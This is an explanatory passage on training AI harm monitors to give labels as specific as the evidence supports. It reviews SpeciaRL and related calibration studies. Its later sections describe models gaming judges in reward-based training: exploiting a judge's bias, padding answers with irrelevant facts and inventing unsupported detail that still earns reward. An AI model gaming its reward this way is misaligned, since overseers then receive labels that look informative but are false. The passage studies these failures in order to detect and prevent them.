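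A strict minimum level of detail would increase a monitor's risk of giving false labels. With the example belief, a ban on "Harm" would leave "Financial harm" as the safest label, with a 5% chance of being false. Banning "Financial harm" as well would raise the lowest possible error rate to 15%, and adding "Fraud" to the ban would raise it to 30%. Allowing only leaves would raise it to 60%.

US rules for coding medical diagnoses handle this better because they require coders to use the most specific code that the patient's record supports. If the record lacks the detail, coders may use an unspecified code but may not choose a more specific one. For a monitor, the equivalent would be to write "Impersonation fraud" when a transcript shows that the caller posed as someone else but doesn't show who. A monitor would break the rule if it always used a vague label, even when the transcript gave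 more detail, or if it confidently guessed details that the transcript didn't give.

It is hard to tell from a register alone whether such rules improve its labels, because a ban on broad entries makes labels more specific whether or not the added detail is true. To find out, someone would have to recheck a sample of cases from before and after the rule against the original evidence, and count both false and missing details.

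The US National Vulnerability Database, which uses MITRE's list, also has one placeholder for reports with too little information and another for weaknesses that the entries it uses don't cover. These are much like "Unspecified" and "Other" in the International Classification of Diseases. If a monitor used both kinds of label, reviewers could search the "Other" cases for new kinds of harm.

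## Training a model to be specific without more errors

Coding rules can tell people to use the most specific label that the evidence supports, but a model usually needs training or careful prompting to do the same. Angheben and colleagues tried to train a model that names objects in photographs to do this, using a method called SpeciaRL. They tested it on flowers, food, pets, cars and aircraft, so the results apply only indirectly to harm labels. The figures for the tree of harms are again worked examples.

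### How vague the model was before training

SpeciaRL's judge compares each answer with the reference label and picks one of six grades, in order from least to most informative.

| Grade | Meaning | Example | Specificity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Names something else | "Cat" for a dog | None |
| Abstain | Declines to answer | "I don't know" | 1 |
| Generic | True but much broader | "Dog" for a samoyed | 2 |
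| Less specific | Names a closely related parent category | "Warbler" for a golden-winged warbler | 3 |
| Specific | Gives the exact name or a synonym | "Panthera leo" for a lion | 4 |
| More specific | Names a subtype of the reference | "Samoyed" when the reference is "dog" | 4 |

Correctness is the share of answers that aren't wrong, so it counts abstentions as correct. Specificity is the average score of those answers divided by 4. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two.

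Before training, Qwen2.5-VL, an open model with 7 billion parameters, gave generic answers to 39.4% of the flower, food and pet photographs and wrong answers to 15.4%. On the car and aircraft photographs, where the reference answer is a particular model of car or aircraft, 74.5% of its answers were generic and 8.1% were wrong. The 4-billion-parameter version of InternVL2.5, another open model, gave generic answers to 54% of the first group and 63% of the second.

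Generic answers can still get a relatively high overall score. A program that always wrote "car" for the cars and "aircraft" for the aircraft would have a correctness of 1 and a specificity of 0.5, for an overall score of 0.67. Qwen2.5-VL scored only 0.69 on these photographs, and both versions of InternVL2.5 in the comparison scored below 0.60.

To find out whether the model lacked the knowledge to be more specific, Angheben and colleagues had it answer each question 64 times and kept the answer with the best grade. Generic answers then fell to 18.7% on the first group of photographs and 24.6% on the second, and wrong answers almost disappeared. The researchers conclude that the model has the knowledge but rarely uses it.

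This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the judge can see the reference answer when it picks the best answer. One of the collections has 102 kinds of flower, and 64 random guesses per photograph would include the right name for 47% of the photographs. A model can therefore occasionally produce the right name without being able to tell that it is right. The results after training are better evidence.

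### Rewarding the best of ten attempts

SpeciaRL uses reinforcement learning, so the model learns from rewards for its own answers. Training repeats these steps over 3,000 photographs of birds:

1. The model looks at a photograph, writes out its reasoning and names the bird. It does this ten times.
2. The judge grades each of the ten answers.
3. The best grade in the group becomes the bar. If the best grade is "more specific", the bar is "specific".
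4. Every answer that reaches the bar gets a reward of 1, and the others get 0.
5. The training algorithm compares each reward with the group's average, by the same formula as for AdaGuard and ProGuard, and adjusts the model.

The bar is meant to match what the model can do. If "warbler" is the best of ten answers, it earns the full reward, so the model isn't pushed to guess a species it can't identify. The next table shows the result of step 5 for four possible groups. A positive number makes an answer more likely, and a negative number makes it less likely.

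| Ten attempts | Bar | Effect on each answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 generic | Generic | None |
| 1 specific, 5 generic, 4 wrong | Specific | Specific +3.0, generic −0.3, wrong −0.3 |
| 4 generic, 6 wrong | Generic | Generic +1.2, wrong −0.8 |
| 10 wrong | Abstain | None |

If all ten answers to a case are generic, they earn the same reward, so training doesn't move the model towards detail. An abstention earns a reward only when every other attempt is wrong or also abstains. If all ten answers are wrong, there is no abstention to reward, so the model learns nothing from the case. After training, the model almost never abstained.

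The second row is the most worrying for a monitor because, once one attempt names the exact category, the scoring penalizes a true but broader answer as much as a false one.

### Results on photographs

The table compares SpeciaRL with the original model and three alternatives. "Exact" combines the grades "specific" and "more specific". In supervised training, the model learned to reproduce written reasoning that ended in the correct label. The exact-match reward gave 1 for the exact name or a subtype and 0 for everything else.

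| Method | Flowers, food, pets: exact | Generic | Wrong | Cars, aircraft: exact | Generic | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39.5% | 39.4% | 15.4% | 4.0% | 74.5% | 8.1% |
| Prompt: "be specific" | 51.2% | 22.4% | 16.8% | 12.8% | 45.6% | 11.0% |
| Supervised training | 66.8% | 6.0% | 19.3% | 23.0% | 11.8% | 14.3% |
| Exact-match reward | 56.8% | 16.2% | 21.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% | 16.7% |
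| SpeciaRL | 69.0% | 10.7% | 15.2% | 26.2% | 5.1% | 14.5% |

On flowers, food and pets, SpeciaRL cut generic answers by almost three quarters without increasing errors. This result also supports the claim that the model already had some of the knowledge, because training on bird photographs can't have taught it the names of flowers. On cars and aircraft, generic answers nearly disappeared, but errors rose from 8.1% to 14.5%.

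The results behind these averages varied widely between collections. Errors fell on flowers and pets, and fell slightly on cars, where most answers became nearly exact. They rose from 13.2% to 18.9% on food and from 6.7% to 20.9% on aircraft. The model gained about three exact aircraft names for each additional error, so whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how harmful an error is.

SpeciaRL's lead over the exact-match reward is also uneven. On the first group of photographs, SpeciaRL scored 0.883 overall and the exact-match reward scored 0.825, but about three quarters of this difference comes from the pets, where the exact-match reward did badly. On the bird photographs held back for testing, the two methods did about equally well, with errors of 6.7% and 6.3%. Rewarding broader answers adds little if a model can learn nearly all the categories from examples.

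A better prompt can provide part of the improvement without any training. One version told the model not to guess, to abstain if unsure, and otherwise to give the most specific label that the visible evidence supported. On flowers, food and pets, specificity rose from 0.74 to 0.81 and correctness stayed at 0.85. Correctness may have held steady partly because abstentions count as correct. A developer could still try this kind of prompt first, since it takes almost no effort.

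### Which label the reward favours

The next table applies four training rewards to the example belief. The direct parent of the true leaf counts as "less specific" and every broader category counts as "generic". The best-of-ten column assumes that the ten attempts include every label in the table. The fixed grades are 1 for an exact answer, 0.75 for a less specific one and 0.5 for a generic one. In the last column, a true label scores a quarter of a point for each level below the root, and a false label loses 1 point.

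| Label | Probability true | Exact match | Best of ten | Fixed grades | Depth, with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 1.00 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Financial harm | 0.95 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.19 |
| Fraud | 0.85 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.43 | **0.28** |
| Impersonation fraud | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | **0.53** | 0.23 |
| Cloned-voice emergency call | 0.40 | **0.40** | **0.40** | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| Fake-executive payment request | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.40 |

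Under the best-of-ten reward, "Impersonation fraud" earns nothing, although it is true 70% of the time. Whenever it is true, another attempt has named the exact leaf and raised the bar, so the reward favours the same guess as exact matching. Even if the model names the right leaf in only 7% of its attempts, a group of ten contains that leaf about half the time. The bar therefore depends on lucky guesses as well as on what the model can reliably identify.

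Under the fixed grades, "Impersonation fraud" scores highest, but "Harm" is a close second and would come first if the probability of "Impersonation fraud" fell below 0.67. "Fraud" and "Harm" both get the "generic" grade, so a monitor that can't confidently name the parent does best by answering "Harm", the empty label. Subtracting a point for errors without changing the grades would make this worse, because "Harm" would keep its 0.50 and every other label would score lower. A harm monitor needs grades that give the empty label nothing, as in the last column.

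Angheben and colleagues compared SpeciaRL with fixed rewards on flowers, food and pets.

| Answers that earn a reward | Generic | Wrong | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact 1 | 16.2% | 21.5% | 0.825 |
| Exact 1, less specific 0.75 | 10.4% | 16.4% | 0.875 |
| Exact 1, less specific 0.75, generic 0.5 | 17.7% | 12.6% | 0.878 |
| The same, with abstaining 0.25 | 11.5% | 16.5% | 0.871 |
| Best of ten (SpeciaRL) | 10.7% | 15.2% | 0.883 |

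The fixed reward in the third row scores within 0.005 of SpeciaRL and makes fewer errors (12.6% against 15.2%). Most of the improvement over exact matching seems to come from giving some credit to broader answers, whether or not the threshold for credit changes.

The difference of 0.005 may also be due to chance. The rewards in the third and fourth rows differ only in how they score abstaining, and neither trained model abstained in the test. The models' error rates still differ by about 4 points, which suggests that results vary considerably between training runs. Changing the number of attempts from 10 to 15 lowered SpeciaRL's score to 0.824, a much larger change than the difference between the two rewards. For a monitor, a fixed reward seems better because a developer can see how it scores each kind of answer and set the penalty for errors directly.

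### Errors on unfamiliar subjects

Whether the error rate stays steady depends on what the model was trained on. Angheben and colleagues trained separate models on flowers, food or pets and tested them on birds. The original model gave wrong answers for 11% of the birds. The error rate rose to 21% after training on food, 29% after flowers and 37% after pets. The models had learned to give specific names, and they did so even for birds they couldn't identify.

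Training on too few examples had a similar effect. After training on only 100 bird photographs, the model gave generic answers just 8.7% of the time on the bird test, but a third of all its answers were wrong. With 3,000 photographs, the error rate was 6.7%. The model seems to need far fewer examples to learn to be specific than to learn to be correct.

Both results matter for novel harms because a monitor has no training examples of them. A monitor trained to be specific about known kinds of fraud could well start giving precise but false names to new kinds. An average error rate over familiar cases wouldn't reveal this. A developer would have to leave whole categories out of the training and compare the error rate on those categories before and after it.

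### Language models that are too specific

Not every model is too vague. In *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) tested language models on factual questions that have correct answers at several levels of detail. For Barack Obama's date of birth, both "August 4, 1961" and "1961" are correct. Their test set, GRANOLA-EQ, has about 12,000 questions with an average of 2.9 levels each. They score answers on accuracy, which accepts a correct answer at any level, and on informativeness, which gives less credit the broader the answer is.

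Counting broader answers as correct raised accuracy by only about 5 points under ordinary use. The models, versions of Google's PaLM 2, rarely gave broad answers and often gave detailed wrong ones. Asked for someone's birthday, a model might produce three different dates in the same year when it could have given just the year.

Yona and colleagues therefore had the model answer several times and then asked it to state what the answers had in common. For the smaller model, errors fell from 50% to 35–37%, and correct broad answers rose from about 5% to 20%. Letting the model say "I don't know" reduced errors by a similar amount, but it then declined to answer far more often. The researchers also warn that broad answers are easier to guess. A model can answer "Russia" because a name sounds Russian, without knowing anything about the person.

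*Why Language Models Hallucinate* attributes this habit partly to how tests are scored. Of the ten popular tests it examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. Under such scoring, a model always does at least as well by guessing "September 30" as by declining to answer, and it gets no credit for "sometime in autumn". Angheben and colleagues suggest that image models may differ because generic names such as "flower" are so common in their training data. A developer should therefore measure whether a monitor is too vague or too specific before choosing a reward, since rewarding detail would make an overly specific monitor worse.

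Training can also teach a model to be less specific. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, sampled 100 answers to each question, grouped similar ones and wrote increasingly broad claims that covered more of them. They then used questions with known answers to find how broad a claim had to be to meet an accuracy target. One model's answer for a singer's birthplace changed from the incorrect "Kiev" to the correct "a major cultural and historical center of Ukraine".

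The accuracy check didn't penalise vagueness, and some of the results contained almost no information. A model trained on these rewrites reduced a birth date to the year when asked for moderate confidence. When asked for higher confidence, it wrote that the person was born on a day "that is not a typical or common birthdate". An untrained model tended to replace names with "someone" or "something". A monitor trained only to meet an accuracy target could likewise learn to write "someone may be harmed".

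### Learning from the model's own agreement

SpeciaRL needs a correct label for every training case, and a novel harm may not have one. *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (Ellinger and Groh, 2026) avoids this requirement for questions about dates and places. The method samples 20 answers to each question and trains the model to give the most specific value that at least 16 of them support. If the answers agree on nothing, the model learns to say it doesn't know.

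On the example belief, 20 attempts would on average include 8 cloned-voice calls, 6 fake-executive requests, 3 other frauds, 2 other financial harms and 1 harm of another kind. "Impersonation fraud" covers 14 of these attempts and "Fraud" covers 17, so the training label would be "Fraud". The rule works like a confidence threshold of 80%, but it measures agreement between attempts, which can be high even when the description is false.

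Ellinger and Groh scored each answer by the share of the possible information it gave, with 0 for declining to answer and −1 for an error. The table shows the average score multiplied by 100.

| Model | Dates, before | Dates, after | Places, before | Places, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5, 1.2 billion parameters | −73.5 | 3.5 | −34.1 | 9.5 |
| Ministral 3, 3 billion | −23.8 | 29.6 | −12.0 | 4.8 |
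| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 20.0 | 37.5 | −19.3 | 12.5 |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion | −2.6 | 15.5 | 19.2 | 16.5 |

The three smaller models improved on both kinds of question and beat a simple rule that reduced every answer to the same level of detail. The largest model got slightly worse on places and did badly on other kinds of question, such as who wrote a book. The original model won more often than the trained one in a comparison that ranks a correct answer above declining and declining above an error. In 916 of the original model's 1,103 wins, the trained model had replaced "I don't know" with a wrong answer.

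Ellinger and Groh also tested answers that say almost nothing, such as "an author" for the question about the book. These generic answers won more often than they lost against every model, before and after training. This partly reflects the scoring rule, which favours whichever answer avoids an error, however little it says.

Another approach is to train models to prefer more informative correct answers. *InFact* (2025) does this and reports gains on the questions from Yona and colleagues. This works for known harms, but for a novel harm someone would first have to write the more informative answer.

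### Gaming the judge

Training reinforces whatever raises the judge's score, but random mistakes in the grades do little damage. When Angheben and colleagues randomly moved 25% of the judge's grades up or down, the overall score fell only from 0.883 to 0.874. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as the true quality plus bias plus random noise. The model can't learn to exploit the noise, because it doesn't consistently raise the score of any particular kind of answer. But if a bias consistently does so, training can push the model further and further toward that kind of answer.

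Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured this on medical and scientific questions. A judge checked each answer against a list of criteria, and the reward was the share of criteria it accepted. Three stronger models checked the same answers but did not affect training. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the reward kept rising while the stronger models' scores levelled off. By the end of training, all three stronger models rejected 65% of the medical criteria that the judge had newly accepted, up from 39% early on. With a better judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

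About 29% of the judges' mistakes were failures of specificity, in which the judge accepted a related concept as equivalent or checked only the broad topic and not the precise claim. A judge with this weakness would accept "a scam involving a phone call" as a label for a cloned-voice emergency call, and training would make such labels more common. The training judge in SpeciaRL was a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, and a model of that name wrongly accepted 31% to 37% of all criteria in the tests by Mahmoud and colleagues. The SpeciaRL judge agreed with a larger judge at least 90% of the time when comparing two short labels, which is a simpler task, but judging descriptions of harm could be closer to the harder task of checking criteria.

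Even with a good judge, the problem remains if the criteria mostly reward the presence of content. In the medical and scientific lists, such criteria made up 90% of the weight. With the better judge, the trained medical model still wrote longer answers with more false claims. The three stronger models chose the trained model's answers on 86% of questions when they used the list of criteria, but chose the original model's answers on 78% when they judged overall quality without the list.

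Rewarding detail can also fill answers with true but irrelevant statements. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), a reward for accuracy and detail raised both measures, but the trained model's answers won only 37% of comparisons with the original model's. It had added general facts that didn't help answer the question. When the researchers rewarded accuracy and relevance, the trained model won 54% of comparisons and still gave more detail than before. A monitor could similarly pad its answers with true remarks about fraud in general.

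### Invented detail

The judge in SpeciaRL is given the two labels but not the photograph, so it can't check any detail that goes beyond the reference. An answer it grades "more specific" still earns the full reward. On the flower photographs, the share of these answers rose from 0.1% to 13.6% during training. Some may be correct subtypes or scientific names, but the grades don't distinguish these from made-up details.

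This problem is worse for harm labels because the references are often broad. If an annotator wrote only "Impersonation fraud" for a cloned-voice call, a judge following its instructions would give full reward to the more specific "Fake-executive payment request". The monitor would learn to add a detail whether or not it was true. The judge should therefore see the case record as well as the reference, and count any detail the record doesn't support as an error.

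Under the instructions, any answer with several options is also wrong. This prevents the model from listing every possibility, but it would also exclude "cloned-voice call or fake-executive request", even though that answer rules out 14 of the 16 leaves. A developer who wants to allow such answers could grade them based on which leaves remain possible.

### Changes for a harm monitor

Wrong references are a larger problem for harm labels than for photographs, where they are already common. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* scored four models' free-text answers against re-annotated labels and found them correct 8 to 11 percentage points more often. In training, a wrong reference penalizes a correct description. The test with random grades suggests that a few scattered mistakes wouldn't matter much. But if annotators always file a new scam under the same existing category,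 the monitor will learn to do so too.

The reward is also less useful for rare harms. If a monitor finds the right name in 1% of its attempts, about 90% of groups of ten attempts won't contain it, and training can only choose among broader answers. More attempts per case would help, but they would also produce more lucky guesses, which raise the specificity required for a reward in SpeciaRL but not under a fixed reward.

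For rare and novel harms, it may be better to leave the model unchanged and combine several answers each time it flags a case. Yona and colleagues used this method. In Ellinger and Groh's tests, it beat their trained version on places for three of the four models. It needs about 20 answers per case, which is a lot of computation for a chatbot but may be practical for a monitor that flags few cases.

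A developer who trains a model on specificity needs a measure of quality that is not part of the reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks such a measure during training and treats a growing gap between it and the reward as a sign that the model is gaming the reward. For a monitor, people could regularly check a sample of labels against the case records and count false details and missing details separately. If the reward rises while false details become more common, training should stop, even if the labels look more informative.
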